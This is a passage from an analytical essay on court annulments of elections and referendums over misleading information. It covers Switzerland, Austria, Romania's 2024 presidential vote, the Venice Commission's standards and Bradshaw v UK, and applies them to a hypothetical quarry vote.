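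Derrer was more successful against the conference of cantonal finance ministers, which had issued a press release about the initiative. The court held that the conference had no right to intervene in a national campaign. But the court let the result stand because the press release had received limited publicity and the result was very clear.

The ministers broke the rules by speaking at all, so the court did not need to decide whether what they said was true. The case shows that a breach alone is not enough to annul a vote, but it is a poor guide to how the court would treat a serious, widely published falsehood followed by a lopsided result.

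### How the Swiss initiative ended without a second vote

After the annulment, the government cancelled its official confirmation of the 2016 result and sent parliament new estimates. It hoped that a tax bill already under discussion could deal with the penalty. Both chambers sent the bill back to the government in late 2019. On 4 February 2020, the committee behind the initiative withdrew its proposal.

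Several voters sued for the second vote. They argued that an annulment is meant to restore confidence in the ballot, which only a repeat vote can do, and that it was bad faith to win a new vote in court and then prevent it. The Federal Chancellery replied that the committee had launched the initiative about ten years earlier and might understandably no longer want all of it. The court sided with the Chancellery in October 2020, because a committee can by law withdraw an initiative until the government sets a date for the vote, and the government had to set a new date.

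This is a reasonable reading of the statute, but the result is odd. The court had annulled the vote to protect the freedom of all voters, and then a committee decided that they would not vote again, so nobody found out what they would have chosen with the right figure. In March 2024, campaigners submitted a new initiative on the same tax complaint, with a title about finally ending discrimination against marriage. The Swiss Federal Assembly's draft *Arrêté fédéral concernant l’initiative populaire «Oui à des impôts fédéraux équitables»* declares the new initiative valid.

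### Early results in Austria

Austria's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential run-off of May 2016, in which Alexander Van der Bellen had narrowly beaten Norbert Hofer. One ground was that the electoral authorities had given early results to selected journalists while people were still voting. Another was irregularities in counting postal votes. There was no evidence of deliberate fraud, according to the *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) by the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. Van der Bellen won the repeat election in December.

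Accurate early results can still affect an election. The Venice Commission gives an example from the first round, which the court was not asked to review. Polling stations in some rural districts closed at noon. After their results came in, supporters of the candidate in second place ran a social media campaign against the candidate in third, who was close behind and could have taken the last run-off spot.

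In Austria, a court can annul a vote if an irregularity could have influenced the result. It considers this test met as soon as someone breaks a rule meant to prevent manipulation, even without proof that any manipulation took place.

This has little to do with whether votes were the voters' own. A person who heard an accurate early result and changed her vote for tactical reasons could explain and defend that choice afterwards. The better objection is about equality, since some voters had information that others lacked. It resembles Christiano's concern with unequal informational power, although he had in mind lasting differences between social groups, and this one lasted a few hours on a Sunday.

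### Romania's annulled presidential election

Romania held the first round of its presidential election on 24 November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent who had been polling at about 5 per cent, came first with 22.94 per cent of the vote. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a liberal, in the runoff on 8 December.

Events then moved quickly:

- On 28 November, the Constitutional Court ordered a recount. On the same day, the country's national defence council reported cyber-attacks and said that one candidate had enjoyed massive exposure and preferential treatment on TikTok.
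- On 2 December, the court confirmed the first-round result.
- On 4 December, President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence documents that the council had discussed.
- On 6 December, the court unanimously annulled the whole election, two days before the run-off.

Dobrescu (2025) summarises the court's reasons in *Annulment of the electoral process for the election of the President*. The court found that voters had been misinformed by a campaign that misused social media algorithms to promote one candidate aggressively. Material supporting him lacked the labels that Romanian law requires on election advertising. He had also reported spending nothing on his campaign, which contradicted the intelligence documents. The court held that voters have a right to accurate information and that the campaign had distorted the expression of their will.

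This reasoning mixes two complaints, that voters believed false or misleading things and that they did not know who was paying for what they saw, or that it was advertising. The second is similar to the problem with the "Do So" campaign in Trinidad and Tobago, whose sponsorship was hidden. It is also easier to establish, because a judge can check whether a video had a label without deciding whether its contents were true.

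Neither complaint shows how many votes changed. Georgescu's rise from 5 to 23 per cent looks suspicious, but polls before an election can be badly out of date. Support for Putin's party Unity also rose steeply in the last month before the Russian election of 1999. Georgescu's voters may also have differed in how they would react to learning that he had hidden his spending. Someone who liked his programme might stand by her vote, while someone who had mistaken a paid campaign for a spontaneous movement might not.

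### Criticism of the Romanian ruling

Lasconi called the annulment "trampling on democracy", according to OSW's *Romania constitutional court annuls presidential election* (2024). Georgescu and the far-right party leader George Simion also condemned it. All three had a political stake, and Lasconi thought the ruling was meant to stop her from becoming president.

Legal scholars were divided over the decision. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024) called it "extreme and deeply concerning" and noted that the same court had refused to annul the first round four days earlier. Carrozzini (2024), in *Shooting Democracy in the Foot?*, thought the evidence of Russian interference made it vital for the court to step in, but criticised how it did so.

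Georgescu took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against the Council of Europe's member states. He argued that the accusations were unsubstantiated and that he had had no chance to answer them. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the court declared his application inadmissible because the European Convention's right to free elections covers only the choice of a legislature, and Romania's president is not part of one. The court therefore did not consider whether the annulment was justified.

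### The Venice Commission's standards

The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly asked the Venice Commission when a constitutional court may annul an election. The commission answered in general terms in January 2025 and declined to judge the Romanian ruling. In *Venice Commission*, the Romanian human rights group APADOR-CH nevertheless read the answer as a finding that Romania had violated several standards. The table compares some of the commission's standards with what happened in Romania.

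| Venice Commission's standard | What happened in Romania |
|---|---|
| A court should annul an election on its own initiative only in exceptional cases, under clear rules | The court acted on its own initiative, under a general power to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure |
| The affected candidates must be able to present evidence and arguments | Georgescu complained that he could not answer the accusations |
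| The decision must identify the violations and the evidence, and must not rest on classified intelligence alone | The court relied on intelligence documents that the president had declassified two days earlier |
| The irregularities must be serious enough that they may have affected the outcome | The court found that the campaign had distorted the vote, but Dobrescu's summary mentions no estimate of how many votes it changed |
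| Breaking the rules on campaign money and transparency can justify annulment, but it is hard to see how a candidate's messages could | The court relied on undeclared funding and missing labels, and also on the misinforming of voters |

The Romanian court compares poorly on procedure. The comparison is less clear on the evidence, because the public can at least criticise declassified documents, although readers may be unable to check their sources.

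The commission also considered how much proof a court should need before annulling a result. Some countries, apparently including Romania, require it to be more likely than not that the irregularities affected the result. Others, such as Germany, require only a realistic possibility. The commission wanted a high threshold, with "genuine and objective doubts" about the result, but thought that demanding proof of an actual effect would go too far. Officials can count ballots cast twice but not votes changed by an unlabelled video, so a court that insisted on proof could never annul a result over breaches of the campaign rules.

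Of the commission's positions, the one on candidates' statements matters most for misled voters. Opponents routinely call each other's claims false, and the commission treats most campaign statements as value judgements protected by free speech. On this view, a candidate who lied about a hospital closure would probably keep her seat, even if the lie decided the election, while a candidate who hid the source of her money might lose hers. That seems backwards if the aim is to protect voters from false beliefs, but it makes more sense as a limit on judges, who would otherwise have to rule on the truth of whole campaigns.

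Norway has gone a little further. A 2022 amendment lets its parliament order a new election if an extraordinary event, which may be a disinformation campaign, has prevented many people from voting. But it does not cover people who voted on the basis of a lie.

### The Romanian rerun

On 11 March 2025, the Constitutional Court rejected Georgescu's candidacy for the new election. Andreescu (2025) critically examines both this ruling and the annulment in *The presidential elections of 2024/2025*. The first round took place on 4 May. Sebastian-Constantin Popescu then asked the Court to annul that round too, complaining that the media had sorted the candidates into "relevant" and "irrelevant" ones (Romanian Constitutional Court, 2025). The run-off went ahead on 18 May, and Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion.

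The rerun gave Romania a president whom voters had chosen, but Georgescu was not on the ballot. It therefore could not show how people would have voted on him without the distortion that the court had blamed on his campaign. The Venice Commission found in 2009 that most of its member states let a candidate stand again even if that candidate's own violations caused the annulment. There may be good legal grounds for barring someone from office, but a court that does so is narrowing the voters' choice rather than protecting it.

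### Bradshaw v United Kingdom

In July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case brought by Ben Bradshaw, Caroline Lucas and Alyn Smith, who had all won seats in the British parliament in 2019. They complained that the British government had neither investigated Russian interference in elections nor set up proper protection against it.

They relied on two parliamentary reports. One, by a House of Commons committee, cited research on articles with an anti-EU slant that Russian state outlets published before the 2016 Brexit referendum. On social media, the articles had 134 million "potential impressions", compared with 33 million for material from the official Leave campaign's website. Potential impressions measure how often people could have seen something, which may be far more often than they read it. The other report, by the Intelligence and Security Committee, criticised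 the government for never assessing Russian interference in the referendum. The government replied that an assessment was unnecessary. It accepted that Russian actors had almost certainly tried to interfere in the 2019 election by spreading leaked documents, but said it had seen no evidence of successful interference in the referendum.

In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the government argued before the European Court of Human Rights that people vote for many complex reasons, so any particular piece of false information online was inherently unlikely to change how someone voted. The applicants answered that the government could not rely on a lack of evidence when their complaint was that it had failed to look for any.

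The claim is probably true, but it does not support the government's conclusion. A false story that is very unlikely to sway any particular reader can still change thousands of votes if it reaches millions of people. Whether that matters depends on the margin and on how many such stories there are.

The applicants' reply is a fair point about the burden of proof, though it does not show that the interference worked. An investigation could have identified who ran the accounts and how many people saw their posts, but measuring changed votes would have required comparing those people with similar voters who had not seen the posts. The Intelligence and Security Committee thought the impact would be difficult or impossible to assess.

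The court ruled unanimously that the United Kingdom had not violated the right to free elections, but it accepted part of the applicants' argument. It said that if there is a real risk that a hostile state's interference will undermine the very essence of that right, a government may have to take measures to protect its elections and keep those measures under review. The court found no separate duty to investigate every credible allegation, but a flagrant failure to investigate could count against a government if it left the government unable to protect voters.

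Governments have wide discretion over which measures to choose. The court acknowledged that Britain's initial response had shortcomings, but pointed to the two parliamentary inquiries, three new Acts of Parliament and two new government bodies. It found that any remaining failings were not serious enough to destroy the right. The judges also warned that measures against disinformation can turn into censorship, and that a government might use them to interfere in its own elections.

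The court did not decide whether Russia had changed any result, and it could not have overturned the Brexit vote, because the right to free elections does not cover referendums of that kind. Judge András Jakab agreed with the outcome but wrote separately that the court's standards in this area were not yet detailed enough.

The court had applied a similarly high standard in an earlier case about domestic media control. In 2012, it ruled on a complaint by the Communist Party of Russia and others about biased television coverage of the 2003 parliamentary election. It held that Russia had a duty to open the media to different viewpoints, and that the arrangements probably had not given all sides equal coverage. But the court found no violation, because the state had taken some steps to make the opposition visible.

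### How these tests would treat the quarry vote

The quarry owners would probably keep their victory in any of these courts. The Swiss duties apply to public authorities, but the owners ran a private newspaper. If the town council had hidden the study instead, a Swiss court would have had a clear breach to consider. The Venice Commission would also allow complaints about private groups and the media. But somebody must still have broken a rule, and few countries require a newspaper to print a particular story.

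Ruth and the other 54 misled residents would have the same reason to disown their votes whether the council or the newspaper had hidden the study. The legal difference has more to do with what a state can safely control. Voters have to be able to rely on an official booklet, and a court that corrects one restrains the government. But if a court decides what a private newspaper should have printed, it gives the state power over the press, which governments such as Hungary's have been eager to get.

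It is easier to ask whether the result might have been different than to work out Goodin's putative will. A Swiss judge needed to know only that a change of 0.84 per cent was a realistic possibility, not how anyone would have voted. It was also obvious that the government should have printed the right number. In Romania it is much harder to say what a fair campaign would have looked like. It might have had the same videos with labels, fewer videos, or the same number without the undeclared money, and each could have produced a different result.

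Courts that look at the margin may also let the most effective deception stand. The quarry won by as much as 65 to 35 only because hiding the study changed so many votes. If hiding it had changed only two votes, turning a 51 to 49 defeat into a 51 to 49 win, a judge would have been more suspicious. The margin measures how many votes would have to change to reverse a result, but it doesn't measure how many the deception has already changed. A court can correct for this by considering how many people the misleading information reached and how important it was to the decision. In the quarry town, it reached everybody and concerned their drinking water.

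The last consideration, whether annulment would do more harm than the flaw, concerns legitimacy, not authenticity. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court will declare a whole election void only if the errors are so serious that it would be intolerable to let parliament's composition stand. A judge applying that standard can accept that voters did not really make a decision and still uphold the result.

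This favours anyone who acts quickly after winning. The Swiss no vote changed nothing, so the court could annul it three years later with little disruption, but a yes vote for a quarry leads to contracts, jobs and excavation. The town could require a delay between the vote and the first digging to give residents time to complain. But the error in the Swiss booklet took more than two years to come to light, even though the government had no strong reason to hide it. The quarry owners had a strong reason to hide the study, and they might keep it secret until the water had already changed.
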